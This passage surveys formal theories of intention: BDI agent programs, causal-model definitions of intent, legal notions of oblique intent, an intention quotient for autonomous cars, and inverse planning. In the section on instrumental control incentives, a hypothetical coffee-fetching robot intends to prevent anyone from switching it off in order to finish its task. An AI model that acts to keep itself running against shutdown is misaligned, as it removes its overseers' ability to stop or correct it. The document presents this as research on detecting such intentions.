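They therefore sketch a further filter, which keeps only the acts the agent has considered that she believes will help cause her overall desires to be satisfied, and they build the partition from those. Buying alcohol and drinking pass this test, but the hangover does not. They don't commit to this filter and say that other accounts of the distinction could replace it. This largely concedes the objection about side effects, because the explanation then comes from an account of desire and causation outside the logic. (Accounts that use causal models develop this idea by intervening on the results.) The logic is still useful for working out what else an agent must intend once her decision problem is given, just as a logic of belief is useful without a theory of what beliefs are.

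The filter gives the right result for Bob, because the loss of the car would satisfy none of his desires. But Dana wants the car destroyed. If she has considered that outcome, it passes the filter along with the payment, and she counts as intending both, although she acts only for the payment.

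## Agent programs that store intentions

The logics of intention describe an agent from the outside, and a modeller decides what goes into the agent's decision problem. A program that controls a robot has to keep its own record of what it is going to do and update that record as the world changes. Many programs of this kind have a *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) architecture, which stores separately what the program takes to be true, what it would like to bring about, and what it has settled on doing.

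Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, designed an architecture for agents with limited computing time. They pointed out that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine her starting assumptions. A planner that assumes the world stays fixed while it reasons ignores this problem. In their architecture, the agent's existing plans limit how much further reasoning she does.

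### How existing plans limit new reasoning

The design distinguishes the plans an agent has adopted from a *plan library*, which contains recipes the agent knows. Bob may know several ways to start a fire without intending to start one. A means-end reasoner proposes ways to carry out the adopted plans, and an opportunity analyser proposes options in response to changes in the surroundings. A filter then removes some proposals, and a deliberation process weighs the rest and produces new intentions.

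An agent who plans to attend a meeting works out how to get there, ignores options that would make her miss it, and assumes in her other planning that she will be there. Filling the gaps in a partial plan can create new conflicts. For example, her plan to spend all her cash at lunch is compatible with her plan to buy a book until she decides to pay for the book in cash.

Suppose that at 9:40 a delivery robot intends to have a parcel in room 12 by 10:00, and the trip takes 15 minutes. The robot has five minutes to spare when three new options come up:

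- *Dropping a letter at room 11 on the way* would add two minutes. This is compatible with the delivery, so it goes on to deliberation.
- *Fetching the post from the basement* would add 12 minutes. The filter removes this option, and the robot never compares the value of the post with the value of the parcel.
- *Recharging a low battery* would add 20 minutes. This is also incompatible, but a low battery is one of the conditions in the robot's *override mechanism*, so the robot deliberates about whether to recharge or deliver first.

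The filter has to use much less computation than deliberation, or it would save none. Bratman and colleagues therefore allowed it to make mistakes. A "leaky" filter sometimes lets through incompatible options, and a "clogged" one sometimes blocks compatible ones. For example, a filter that compares only times and places would be leaky, because it would let through a request to lend out the trolley that the robot needs for its parcel.

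### One cycle of a BDI program

According to *Planning Agents*, the first implemented BDI architecture was the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky described in 1987. In PRS, an interpreter connects the system's goals, current intentions, plan library and database of beliefs. In 1996 Anand Rao introduced AgentSpeak(L), a small programming language based on systems of this kind. The designer writes the plans in advance, and the program chooses among them while it runs.

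The delivery robot could have these four plans:

```
+!delivered(P, R) : at(depot)
    <- pick_up(P); !at(R); put_down(P).

+!at(R) : clear(corridor_a)
    <- go_via(corridor_a, R).

+!at(R) : clear(corridor_b)
    <- go_via(corridor_b, R).

-!at(R) : clear(corridor_b)
    <- !at(R).
```

Each plan starts with the event that triggers it. "+!" marks a new goal and "-!" marks the failure of a goal. The condition after the colon must be true for the plan to apply, and the steps come after the arrow. A step that begins with "!" is a subgoal, for which the program has to find another plan. (The failure event comes from Jason, a Java interpreter for an extended version of the language.)

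The program repeats the following cycle:

1. It updates its beliefs from its sensors and adds any new events to a queue.
2. It takes one event and finds the plans with a matching trigger.
3. It keeps the plans whose conditions it believes to be true, and selects one.
4. It pushes that plan onto a stack. A request from outside starts a new stack, while a plan for a subgoal goes on top of the stack that produced the subgoal.
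5. It chooses a stack and executes one step of the plan on top.

Each stack is one intention. In the trace below, someone asks for a parcel in room 12, and a barrier blocks the entrance to corridor A.

| Cycle | Event | Stack, from the bottom up | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request for delivery | Delivery | Pick up the parcel |
| 2 | None | Delivery | Post the subgoal of being at room 12 |
| 3 | New subgoal | Delivery, corridor A | Enter corridor A, which fails |
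| 4 | Failure of the subgoal | Delivery, corridor A, recovery | Post the subgoal again |
| 5 | New subgoal | Delivery, corridor A, recovery, corridor B | Go through corridor B |
| 6 | None | Delivery | Put down the parcel |

After cycle 3 the sensors detect the barrier, and the program deletes its belief that corridor A is clear. In cycle 5 only the plan for corridor B applies. When that plan succeeds, the recovery plan finishes too, and the interpreter removes both, along with the failed plan for corridor A. The delivery plan stays on the stack throughout, so the robot doesn't have to decide again whether to deliver the parcel.

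If corridor B is also blocked, the recovery plan doesn't apply, and the program drops the whole intention with the parcel still in the robot's gripper. It has no applicable plan left, but it need not believe that delivery is impossible, since someone might move the barrier in five minutes. By Cohen and Levesque's definition, it therefore never had a persistent goal of delivering the parcel.

A basic AgentSpeak(L) interpreter also has no compatibility filter. If a second request sends the robot to the basement, the program starts a second stack and may alternate between the two, taking a step towards room 12 and then one towards the basement. The designer can prevent this by writing a better rule for choosing among stacks, but the language does not require one.

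### When commitment pays

Bratman and colleagues called an agent *cautious* if it reconsiders an intention when an incompatible option comes up, and *bold* if it does not. They illustrated the difference with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a faulty display by replacing its picture tube, and takes a new tube along.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Result |
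|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned down | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Caution pays, because this is much cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders, and repairs it | Caution doesn't pay, because repair is only slightly better and the decision takes too long |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again | Reconsiders, and replaces it anyway | Caution doesn't pay |
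| A different spare tube, worse than Rosie's | Uses its own tube without reconsidering | Boldness pays |
| A slightly better spare tube, when comparing them is easy | Uses its own tube without reconsidering | Boldness doesn't pay |
| A slightly better spare tube, when comparing them would displace important work | Uses its own tube without reconsidering | Boldness pays |

In the last case Rosie installs an inferior tube, but its design is not at fault, because the effort of comparing tubes would have outweighed the benefit. No override mechanism gets every case right. If tubes are expensive, it makes sense for Rosie to reconsider whenever it finds an alternative to replacing one, even though some of that thinking will be wasted. Making Rosie less willing to reconsider would save effort but increase the risk of missing a cheap repair. An agent could also adjust its own thresholds, raising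 them after too much fruitless deliberation and lowering them after too many missed opportunities.

Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, described a simulated grid for testing how often each strategy helps an agent. The grid contains obstacles, tiles and holes, and the agent scores by pushing tiles into holes, which appear and disappear as it works. They used it to evaluate a version of the filtering strategy.

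Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler version without tiles, in which the agent scores by reaching a hole before it vanishes. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent. Their bold agents finished each plan before making another, and their cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity.

Suppose a hole is ten moves away, each move takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes two. A bold agent that plans once arrives after 12 units, while a cautious agent that plans before every move needs 30. If the hole lasts for 20 units, only the bold agent scores. But if the hole vanishes after the bold agent's third move, its remaining seven moves are pointless, whereas a cautious agent would notice the next time it planned. If planning took no time, both agents would arrive after ten units, and caution would have no disadvantage.

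Kinny and Georgeff found that bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, while cautious agents tended to do better when it changed quickly. Researchers who later replicated and extended the experiments found that the value of filtering depends significantly on the environment. The results support Bratman's claim that commitment helps agents with limited time, but they don't support a fixed degree of commitment. Filtering may also help an agent like Rosie more than these results suggest, because every option in the simplified Tileworld is a hole and holes are easy to compare.

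A single-minded agent in Rao and Georgeff's sense, for example, falls between these extremes. It would drop its target when it saw that the hole had gone, which would avoid the seven pointless moves without replanning after every step.

### Intentions with missing details

People often form an intention before they know exactly what it involves, and may leave the details to someone else. Hunsberger and Ortiz (2008), in *Dynamic intention structures I*, designed a data structure for such intentions. In their main example a woman called Alice, who has nothing to do with the garage cases, intends to rent a car but has no particular car in mind. An ordinary formula for her intention is:

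IntTh(Alice, id1, ∃x (Done(rent@agt(Alice)@obj(x)) ∧ Car(x)))

IntTh means "intends that", id1 is a label for the intention, and the symbol @ attaches details to an action. The formula is true if Alice intends there to be a car that she has rented. But x has no meaning outside the formula, so if a friend intends to drive the car that Alice rents, the formula for his intention can't refer to the same x.

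A *dynamic intention structure* stores the parts of the intention in labelled fields, so that other records can refer to them. Its most useful feature is that it separates choices that the agent will make from choices that belong to someone else. Alice first creates an empty record, then adds a variable for the car, the condition that it be a car, and the action of renting it. Later she decides that it should be blue and agrees to let Zoe, who works for the rental company, choose it. The record changes as follows:

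| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Choices for Alice to make | The car | None |
| Choices for others to make | None | The car is whichever blue car Zoe selects |
| Action | Rent the car | Rent the car from Zoe |
| Conditions | It is a car | It is a blue car |
| Subsidiary record | None | Zoe selects a blue car |

Zoe has a separate record of her intention. She may add steps to it that Alice never hears about, such as putting on her glasses to look at the cars. If Alice then asks for an economy model, Alice adds that condition to her record, and Zoe adds it to hers if she agrees.

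The structure can also connect an end with the chosen means. If Alice intends to get a car and decides to rent one, her original intention becomes "get whatever car I rent", and she forms another intention to rent a car. If she can't rent one, she still has a reason to look for another way to get a car, such as borrowing.

The 2008 operations only add information, so they can't remove the condition that the car be blue. Ortiz and Hunsberger added a method for changing an intention in *On the Revision of Dynamic Intention Structures*. The method starts with the new decision and restores as much of the old record as is consistent with it, first the structure of the plan, then its general conditions, and finally the particular objects chosen.

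In their example, an agent intends to get a truck by renting it and then to load it. He decides to rent Car39, which is a car. Since nothing is both a car and a truck, the method deletes the condition that the vehicle be a truck and keeps the rest, so the agent now intends to rent and load Car39. When he later decides not to rent, the method deletes both the rental and the choice of Car39.

This leaves an intention to get something and load it. The method does not restore the requirement that the thing be a truck, although someone who wanted a truck and gave up on renting a car would probably go back to looking for a truck. The method works better in another part of the example, where the agent has promised to use a particular hand truck to help someone and then decides to use it for his own loading. He still intends to help with a hand truck, but no longer with that one.

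### The garage cases in an intention store

In a BDI program, Bob's stack starts with the goal of being paid and Carl's with the goal of destroying the car. Both stacks contain the step of burning the garage. Bob expects the fire to destroy the car, and he may base other plans on the assumption that Alice won't be driving to work on Monday. But he doesn't look for ways to destroy the car, and he doesn't reject options that would save it. The car's loss therefore has only one of the three roles that Bratman and colleagues gave to plans, which is good reason to classify it as a side effect.

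BDI programs also handle Dana's case better than the earlier representations. Her store of desires can contain both the payment and the loss of the car, while her stack contains only the payment. Her twin has the same desires but a different stack. The program updates the stack when it selects a plan, so the designer doesn't have to know in advance which reason Dana will act on.

The record can still be wrong about her reason. Suppose the designer writes a plan that burns the garage in response to the goal of being paid, but on the condition that Alice's car is inside. Dana's stack then contains only the payment goal, although she would not have lit the fire if the car had been elsewhere. Finding out what she was acting for would require examining how the plan depends on the car as well as reading the stack.

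Commitment also depends on the plans the designer writes. AgentSpeak(L) checks a plan's condition only when it selects the plan. If Bob's program adopts its plan on Monday and waits until Friday, and the insurer cancels the policy on Wednesday, the program will still burn the garage unless another plan responds to the cancellation by dropping the intention.

The context test is easier to pass, because the same step can belong to different stacks and each plan's condition can require the right surroundings. The descriptions under which the program acts intentionally depend on the terms the designer supplied, as they do with a planner's goal formula.

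### Bridewell's nine functions

Bridewell lists nine functions that people expect of intentions. The table applies this list to the delivery robot, following his analysis of AlphaGo.

| Function | Delivery robot | AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
| **Planning** | | |
| Stores the results of deliberation | Yes, on the stack | No |
| Commits to future action | Yes, until its plans run out | No, only to the current move |
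| Coordinates with its future self | Only with a compatibility filter | No |
| **Action** | | |
| Has the skill to carry out the intention | If the designer's plans work | Yes |
| Can report the current intention | Yes, by printing the stack | Yes, since the move is also the report |
| Reports clearly and truthfully | If the goals have accurate names | Yes, as moves in a game of Go |
| **Control** | | |
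| Represents intentions at several levels | Goals and subgoals, but not movements | No |
| Guides and monitors the action | It detects failed steps | No |
| Has triggering conditions | Yes, for every plan | No |

The entry on stored deliberation slightly understates what AlphaGo stores between turns. AlphaGo chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, and it keeps the relevant part of that search for its next turn. This saves computation but doesn't commit AlphaGo to any continuation, because further search can lead it to choose a different move.

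The robot does least well on control. Bridewell draws here on the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie, who distinguishes three levels of intention. Someone may intend to take a pen from her desk, then pick out a particular pen, then guide her hand towards it. If she fails to grasp it, she can try a different movement, choose another pen, or change her plan. The robot's program treats going through a corridor as a single step, so it can choose another corridor but would need a separate control system to steer around a chair.

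People also expect intentions to direct attention. In one of Bridewell's examples, a driver retuning the radio misses a clearly marked exit. She might have avoided this with a simple rule, such as "When I am near my exit, I will listen to the GPS." An AgentSpeak(L) plan has much the same form, connecting a trigger with a response. But a stack doesn't by itself determine what the robot notices. A person carrying a parcel to room 12 would probably read a note on the door saying that the recipient had moved to room 14, while the robot would ignore it unless the designer had written a plan for notes. Bridewell makes a related criticism of BDI systems in general. Knowing a person's plans helps us predict which objects and events will matter to her, but the same may not be true of a BDI program.

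He recommends that researchers assume each working model of intention lacks some function, identify that function, and build a model that includes it. They can also apply this method to agents built on language models. Such an agent may write a list of tasks and read it back before each step. This resembles storing the results of deliberation, but a language model can read an entry and do something else, whereas an AgentSpeak(L) interpreter has to execute what is on its stack.

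An experimenter could run the agent on the same task with its list of intentions intact, with one entry deleted, and with one entry altered. If the agent behaved the same way each time, the list would probably have little effect on what it did. If changing the list changed the agent's behaviour, the experimenter would still need to test for commitment, for example by introducing a slightly better option halfway through, as when a new hole appears in the Tileworld.

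## Intention defined by causal models

An experimenter who cannot read an agent's stored intentions can change the agent's circumstances instead. Suppose the insurer promises to pay Bob whether or not his garage burns. If he then leaves the garage alone, he was probably going to light the fire for the payment. If instead Alice's car is going to the scrapyard anyway, he still has as much reason to light the fire. Several definitions of intention use such comparisons, combining the agent's utilities with a causal model.

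### Structural causal influence models

A *structural causal influence model* is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with a rule, called a *structural function*, for calculating each effect. The rule may use a random input from outside the diagram as well as the effect's causes. The agent chooses the value of a *decision variable*. *Chance variables* describe what else happens, and *utility variables* are numbers whose expected total the agent tries to maximise. A *setting* specifies every random input, and together with the agent's policy it determines the value of every variable.

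Bob's model has a decision D (1 for lighting the fire, 0 for leaving the garage alone), chance variables I for the payment and C for the destruction of the car, and a utility U:

- I = D
- C = D
- U = 10I − 2D

An intervention replaces one rule and leaves the others unchanged. Setting I to 1 by intervention gives Bob the payment even if D is 0. This removes the fire's influence on the payment but not its influence on the car, so it separates two results that occur together in every world Bob believes possible.

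The diagram can represent the world as it is or as the agent believes it to be. Definitions of intention normally use the agent's version. If Bob had never heard of Alice's car, his model would not contain C, and he could not intend to destroy it.

### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines three concepts, starting with intended action. An agent intended what she did if she had at least one alternative and expected no alternative to be better. Someone having an epileptic seizure has no alternative, so the seizure is not an intended action. The definition also excludes weak-willed actions, such as taking another drink despite ranking it below going home.

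The second definition covers intending to *affect* certain variables. It compares the action with a *reference set* of alternatives that the modeller chooses. An agent intends to affect a variable if it belongs to some set of variables with two properties:

1. If the variables in the set took the values that her action gives them, some alternative in the reference set would be at least as good for her as the action is.
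2. No smaller part of the set has the first property.

The trolley problem shows how this definition separates means from side effects. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one man. If each death is worth −1, pulling the lever is worth −1. If the man died anyway and nobody pulled the lever, all six people would die, for a worse value of −6, so the person at the lever does not intend to affect whether he dies. In a variant called *loop*, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. If the collision happened anyway, the five would survive even if nobody pulled the lever. That outcome is worth −1, the same as pulling the lever, so the person at the lever intends the trolley to hit the man. People typically judge pulling the lever less permissible in *loop*.

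The choice of reference set can change which outcomes an agent is said to intend. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man values his pay at 5, impressing his girlfriend at 3, pleasing his parents at 2 and working itself at −1. He takes a job that pays and impresses his girlfriend, with a total value of 7, over an equally well-paid job that would please his parents, with a total value of 6. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn money and to impress her, but compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her. Both results are reasonable if the first is meant to explain why he works and the second why he chose this job, but the modeller has to decide which to explain. If the woman visiting her sister compares her nine o'clock train only with an equally good one at ten, she does not intend to affect anything by taking it.

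The third definition covers intending to *bring about* a particular value of a variable. The agent must intend to affect the variable, the value must be possible given her action, and no other possible value can be better for her. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but she intends to bring about survival, even if the patient dies.

### The 2024 definition and the garage cases

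Ward and colleagues keep the comparison but apply it to particular results instead of whole variables. Put simply, an agent intends a result if guaranteeing it under some other policy would make that policy at least as good as her own, and no smaller set of results would do so. In full, an agent who follows policy π intentionally causes certain results in setting e if:

1. The results belong to a set of results Y, possibly larger, and each result in Y has a list of settings in which π produces it. The lists for the results in question include e.
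2. There is an alternative policy π′ in the reference set for which

   EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with each result in Y guaranteed in its listed settings)

3. Neither Y nor any list of settings can be made smaller without breaking the inequality.

The garage cases need only one setting, and leaving the garage alone is the only alternative:

| | Light the fire | Leave the garage alone | Leave it, payment guaranteed | Leave it, car's loss guaranteed | Leave it, both guaranteed |
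|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Carl | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Dana | 18 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

For Bob, guaranteeing the payment raises the value of leaving the garage alone from 0 to 10, which is more than the fire's value of 8, so he intends the payment. Guaranteeing the loss of the car leaves the value at 0, so he does not intend the loss. Guaranteeing both also gives 10, but condition 3 rules out the larger set because the payment is enough on its own. Carl's results are the reverse. Even if Bob regretted the loss and scored it −3, he would not intend it, since leaving the garage alone with the car destroyed would be worth −3, compared with 5 for the fire. The test improves on a utility ordering alone because it depends on what the fire contributes as well as how much Bob values each result.

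For Dana, guaranteeing either result alone gives less than 18, while guaranteeing both gives 20. Because both are needed to reach 18, she counts as intending both results, although she acts only for the payment. Her twin has the same numbers and so counts as having the same intentions.

The definition allows sets of several outcomes because guaranteeing one intended outcome may not change what the agent does. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a bomber who wants two people dead and values each death at 50. He would plant the bomb for either death alone, so guaranteeing one would not stop him, and a definition that tested outcomes one at a time would count him as intending neither. Ward and colleagues describe a donor who wants to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 6 and the donation costs 10, so donating is worth 8 overall. She would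 still donate if one benefit were guaranteed, since keeping her money would be worth only 6, but not if two were guaranteed, since keeping it would then be worth 12. Each benefit therefore belongs to a smallest set of outcomes whose guarantee would change her decision, so she intends all three. She does not intend to receive the charity's newsletter, which she does not care about, because it is never part of such a set.

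These answers are right for the bomber and the donor, who act on all the reasons they have. Dana differs from them only in which of her reasons she acts on, and the model's arrows and utilities don't represent that difference.

The definition, like a utility ordering, needs utilities for combinations that the agent thinks impossible. The computer scientist Hal Ashton objects to this in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021). He asks whether a plane owner who plans to bomb his own plane should receive utility from an insurance payment when there has been no explosion. If so, Ashton suspects that the utility function already contains causal information.

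### The recommender and the sleeping user

Ward and colleagues use a recommendation program to show why they replaced the definition of bringing about a result. The program's user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama. She watches anything that matches her preference, and she watches addictive content whatever her preference. The program shows her addictive content. Sometimes she falls asleep with the app running. The program cannot influence this, but it gets an even higher score when it happens.

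Suppose the user falls asleep one time in five, and let the score be 3 when she is asleep, 1 when she watches awake and 0 when she does not watch. Since sleep is the best result possible under the program's policy, the 2018 definition implies that the program intends to make her sleep and does not intend to make her watch while awake. Both conclusions are wrong. The program has no influence over whether she sleeps, and it shows addictive content because an awake user will watch it.

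The newer definition reverses both answers. The addictive policy has an expected score of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Always showing comedy scores 1.0, because an awake user who prefers drama stops watching. Guaranteeing that she watches in those settings raises the comedy policy's score to 1.4, so the program intends her to watch there. Comparing the addictive policy with always showing drama gives the same result for comedy lovers. Condition 3 removes the settings in which the user is asleep, because she sleeps under every policy and adding those settings changes nothing.

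Ashton also thinks it too strict to require the best possible result, since people often aim for one that is merely good enough.

### Causes and paths in the diagram

Ward and colleagues proved that if an agent intentionally causes a result, her decision is an *actual cause* of it in her own model. Roughly, a decision is an actual cause if the result would not have happened without it, perhaps with some other facts held fixed. Suppose Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock, and Billy would have thrown his own rock if she had not. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would still have broken, because Billy would have thrown. But if we hold fixed that Billy did not throw, the bottle would not have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw is an actual cause.

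The converse does not hold. If Suzy knows about Billy, she believes the bottle will break whatever she does, so by the definition she does not intentionally cause it to break. This result is right for the sleeping user but less convincing for Suzy, who may have thrown her rock to break the bottle. A modeller could add a variable for who breaks it, but only if Suzy cares about that.

Because the agent uses her own model, she also cannot intentionally cause a result through a connection she does not know about. Chisholm's driver, for example, did not intentionally kill his uncle.

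A second theorem rules out some intentions from the diagram alone. An agent can intend a result only if a path of arrows runs from her decision to the result and on to one of her utilities. Bob's diagram has the path D → I → U but no arrow from C to U, so no choice of numbers would make him intend the loss of the car. Conversely, whenever such a path exists, the agent intends the result under some choice of numbers, but not necessarily under all of them. The Bob who regrets the loss has an arrow from C to U and still does not intend it.

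The same paths identify *instrumental control incentives*, which Tom Everitt and colleagues had earlier defined to formalise instrumental goals. An agent with an optimal policy has such an incentive if she would gain or lose by controlling a variable through her decision, independently of the decision's other effects. The incentive is defined for optimal policies, whereas an intention depends on why a particular agent chose her policy. For example, a robot that fetches coffee may have to acquire beans, run the espresso machine and prevent anyone from switching the robot off first. If it does all this to fetch the coffee, it intends each step, including staying switched on, because it could skip any step whose outcome was already guaranteed.

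### Inferring intention from behaviour

Because researchers usually cannot inspect an AI system's world model or utilities, Ward and colleagues also define *behavioural intention*. They treat the agent as a *policy oracle*, a function that gives the policy the agent would adopt under each intervention on its environment. The agent behaviourally intends a set of results if guaranteeing all of them would change its policy but guaranteeing only some of them would not, or if the set is part of a larger set that meets this condition.

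This version agrees with the subjective one under two conditions:

- *Robust optimality*: under every intervention, the agent adopts a policy that maximises its expected utility.
- *No loyalty in ties*: the agent keeps its original policy only if that policy is strictly better than the alternative.

The proof relies mainly on the first condition. Guaranteeing results that the original policy produces anyway does not change that policy's value, so if an optimal agent switches to a new policy, the new one must be at least as good. This is the inequality in the subjective definition. The second condition covers ties. If Bob lost nothing by lighting the fire, a guaranteed payment would make both options worth 10. He would subjectively intend the payment, but if he burned the garage anyway out of habit, his behaviour would not reveal that intention.

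On the behavioural version, Dana can differ from her twin only by breaking the first condition. Suppose she would leave the garage alone if the payment were guaranteed, even though burning it would still gain her 8. She would then behaviourally intend only the payment. An optimal Dana would still light the fire, to destroy the car. That does not show that she was acting to destroy the car in the original case, because guaranteeing the payment gives her a new decision, which she may make for a different reason.

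A practical test uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin while avoiding enemies. The coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. Researchers trained an agent on such levels and found that it kept running to the end even when they put the coin directly in front of it. Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in many places stop heading for the end when a coin is in front of them, and these agents count as intending to get it.

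The conclusion about the first agent is slightly too strong. The experiment shows that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason, but under the definition it could still be one of several reasons. Ruling that out would mean testing every minimal set that includes the coin, which Ward and colleagues concede is infeasible. Still, it is hard to think what the other reasons could be for an agent that ignores coins placed elsewhere.

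They also applied the behavioural test to GPT-4, by adding sentences to its prompts that made a result certain.

### What the law requires

Ashton approaches the subject from criminal law, because a definition that differs from what courts use gives a programmer little protection. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, reviews mostly English and American law. An early version of the paper has twelve requirements for a definition. Ward and colleagues compare theirs with seven from the later journal version:

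| Requirement | Does the 2024 definition meet it? |
|---|---|
| The agent foresees that its action can cause the result | Yes |
| The result need only be foreseeable, not likely | Yes, any chance above zero is enough |
| Foresight and causation depend on the agent's own view | Yes |
| Intent does not depend on success | Yes, because it depends on the agent's model |
| Necessary means to an intended result are also intended | Yes |
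| Side effects can be indirectly intended | No |
| Intending a future result requires commitment to future action | Yes, according to Ward and colleagues |

The second requirement prevents people from escaping responsibility by choosing methods that are unlikely to succeed. If an assassin fires from so far away that he will probably miss, but hits his target, he still intended to kill. The fifth requirement follows a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court held that he intended to corrupt a public official, whatever his final purpose.

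The claim about commitment is weaker than the others. Ward and colleagues argue that an agent commits its later decisions when it chooses a policy. But their definition allows the agent to choose another policy the next day. If Bob wakes up on Thursday feeling lazy and adopts a policy of staying in bed, he has different intentions from then on. The definition identifies what he intends when he chooses a policy, but doesn't specify when he should drop that intention.

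The sixth requirement concerns *oblique intent*, the common-law name for indirect intent. Its standard example is close to Bob's case. A plane owner hides a bomb on his plane to collect the insurance, knowing that the passengers will almost certainly die if it explodes. He does not act in order to kill them, but English courts can convict him of murder. Ashton adds this category to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's framework. If an agent intends one result, it obliquely intends a separate side effect when either of these probabilities is above a threshold C:

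- P(side effect, given the action)
- P(side effect, given the action and the intended result)

The definition needs the second probability to cover unreliable bombs. If the bomb has a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding, the passengers will probably survive. But if the owner gets what he wants, they are certain to die, so he obliquely intends their deaths. Bob is certain that his fire will destroy the car, so he obliquely intends its destruction. The formula also covers trivial side effects. In Ashton's example, the owner could have gone shopping instead, so he obliquely intends not to go shopping.

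Ashton's own definition of direct intent makes this category harder to keep separate. It counts a result as the agent's aim if the agent desires it, or if some alternative was less likely to cause it. Leaving the garage alone was less likely to destroy the car, so Bob would directly intend its destruction. Ashton defends the second condition because courts cannot observe a defendant's aims and so infer them from conduct. This may describe courts accurately, but the condition removes the distinction between Bob and Carl.

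### The intention quotient

An investigator may want to know how strong the evidence is instead of getting a yes or no. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a score for this. They model the agent and its surroundings as a *Markov decision process*, which lists the possible states, the actions available and the probability of each next state. For a given event, such as a collision, the score in one state is:

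intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

P_agent is the probability of the event if the agent follows its policy, while P_max and P_min are the highest and lowest probabilities under any policy allowed in the comparison. The denominator is the *scope of agency*, which measures how much the agent can affect the event. Suppose a car's probability of hitting a pedestrian could be as high as 0.6 or as low as 0.1, depending on its policy, and is 0.5 under the policy it follows. Its scope of agency is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and its quotient is (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.8.

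For a sequence of states, the quotient is an average weighted by the scope of agency in each state. If the car has a quotient of 0.8 and a scope of agency of 0.5 in one state, and a quotient of 0.2 and a scope of 0.1 in a later one, the average is (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.7. The car's behavior therefore has little effect on the average when the car can hardly affect the outcome.

In the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) applies the method to a simulated collision at a crossing where a parked truck blocks the view and a puddle makes the road slippery. Cano Córdoba counts a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, provided that agency is at least 0.5. In the original collision, the quotient was 0.73 and agency was 0.18, so the evidence was insufficient. The program then generated variations of the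 collision with a different puddle, a more or less cautious pedestrian, or no truck. With 20 variations added, the quotient rose to 0.84 and agency to 0.50, which met the thresholds for evidence that the car intended the collision.

The thesis also compares three simulated drivers in one run each:

| Driver | Scenarios analysed | Quotient | Agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
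| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

These verdicts match how Cano Córdoba designed the drivers, so they illustrate the method more than they validate it. He suggests testing whether the scores also match people's judgements. The thesis includes a proof that an agent's quotient for avoiding an event is 1 minus its quotient for reaching it, so the cautious driver scores 0.86 for avoiding the pedestrian.

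The quotient does not use the agent's utilities, so it fails the side-effects test. Bob's fire raises the probability of both the payment and the car's destruction from 0 to 1, so both have a quotient of 1. Carl and Dana get identical scores. Variations can help, but the investigator has to think of moving the car. If Alice parks elsewhere and Carl has the means to follow the car, his policy will still lead to its destruction, while Bob's will not. Bob's average over the two equally weighted cases falls to 0.5, and further variations would lower it.

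The thesis adds a definition of commitment that resembles Cohen and Levesque's. From some moment on, the agent's quotient must stay above a threshold whenever the event is still possible and not yet practically certain. Bob may therefore give up on the payment when his insurer cancels the policy, but not because he feels lazy. The investigator must also fix the starting moment, because otherwise any agent could count as committed from the last moment of the story, when the event has already happened or become impossible and the condition is trivially true.

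The quotient does not use the agent's beliefs either. Cano Córdoba describes a car whose camera misreads 30 as 80 on speed-limit signs. In 30 km/h zones it accelerates to 80, so it scores as intentionally speeding, although it is trying to drive at the limit. He defends the score because the car speeds systematically and endangers other road users as much as a car designed to speed would. That is a good reason to hold the manufacturer accountable, but the car's misreading of the sign still explains its behaviour better than an intention to speed does.

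## Inferring goals by inverting a planner

A planner takes a goal and returns actions, but an investigator who finds a burned garage knows the action and has to infer the goal. *Inverse planning* does this by estimating, for each goal the arsonist might have had, how likely someone with that goal would be to act as he did.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare inferring goals from actions to vision. Computer graphics calculates an image from a scene, and vision works back from the image to the scene. In both vision and goal inference, many different causes could have produced the same evidence, so the observer needs prior assumptions.

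### Bayes' rule for goals

Bayes' rule combines two quantities, the probability of the goal before anyone saw the actions and the probability of the actions given the goal:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer still has to scale the results to add up to 1. To calculate P(actions | goal), most models assume that agents usually choose good actions but sometimes make mistakes. Better actions are exponentially more likely:

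P(action | goal) = exp(β × value of the action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. If β is 0, she chooses at random. If β is 1, she is about 2.7 times as likely to choose one action as another worth 1 less.

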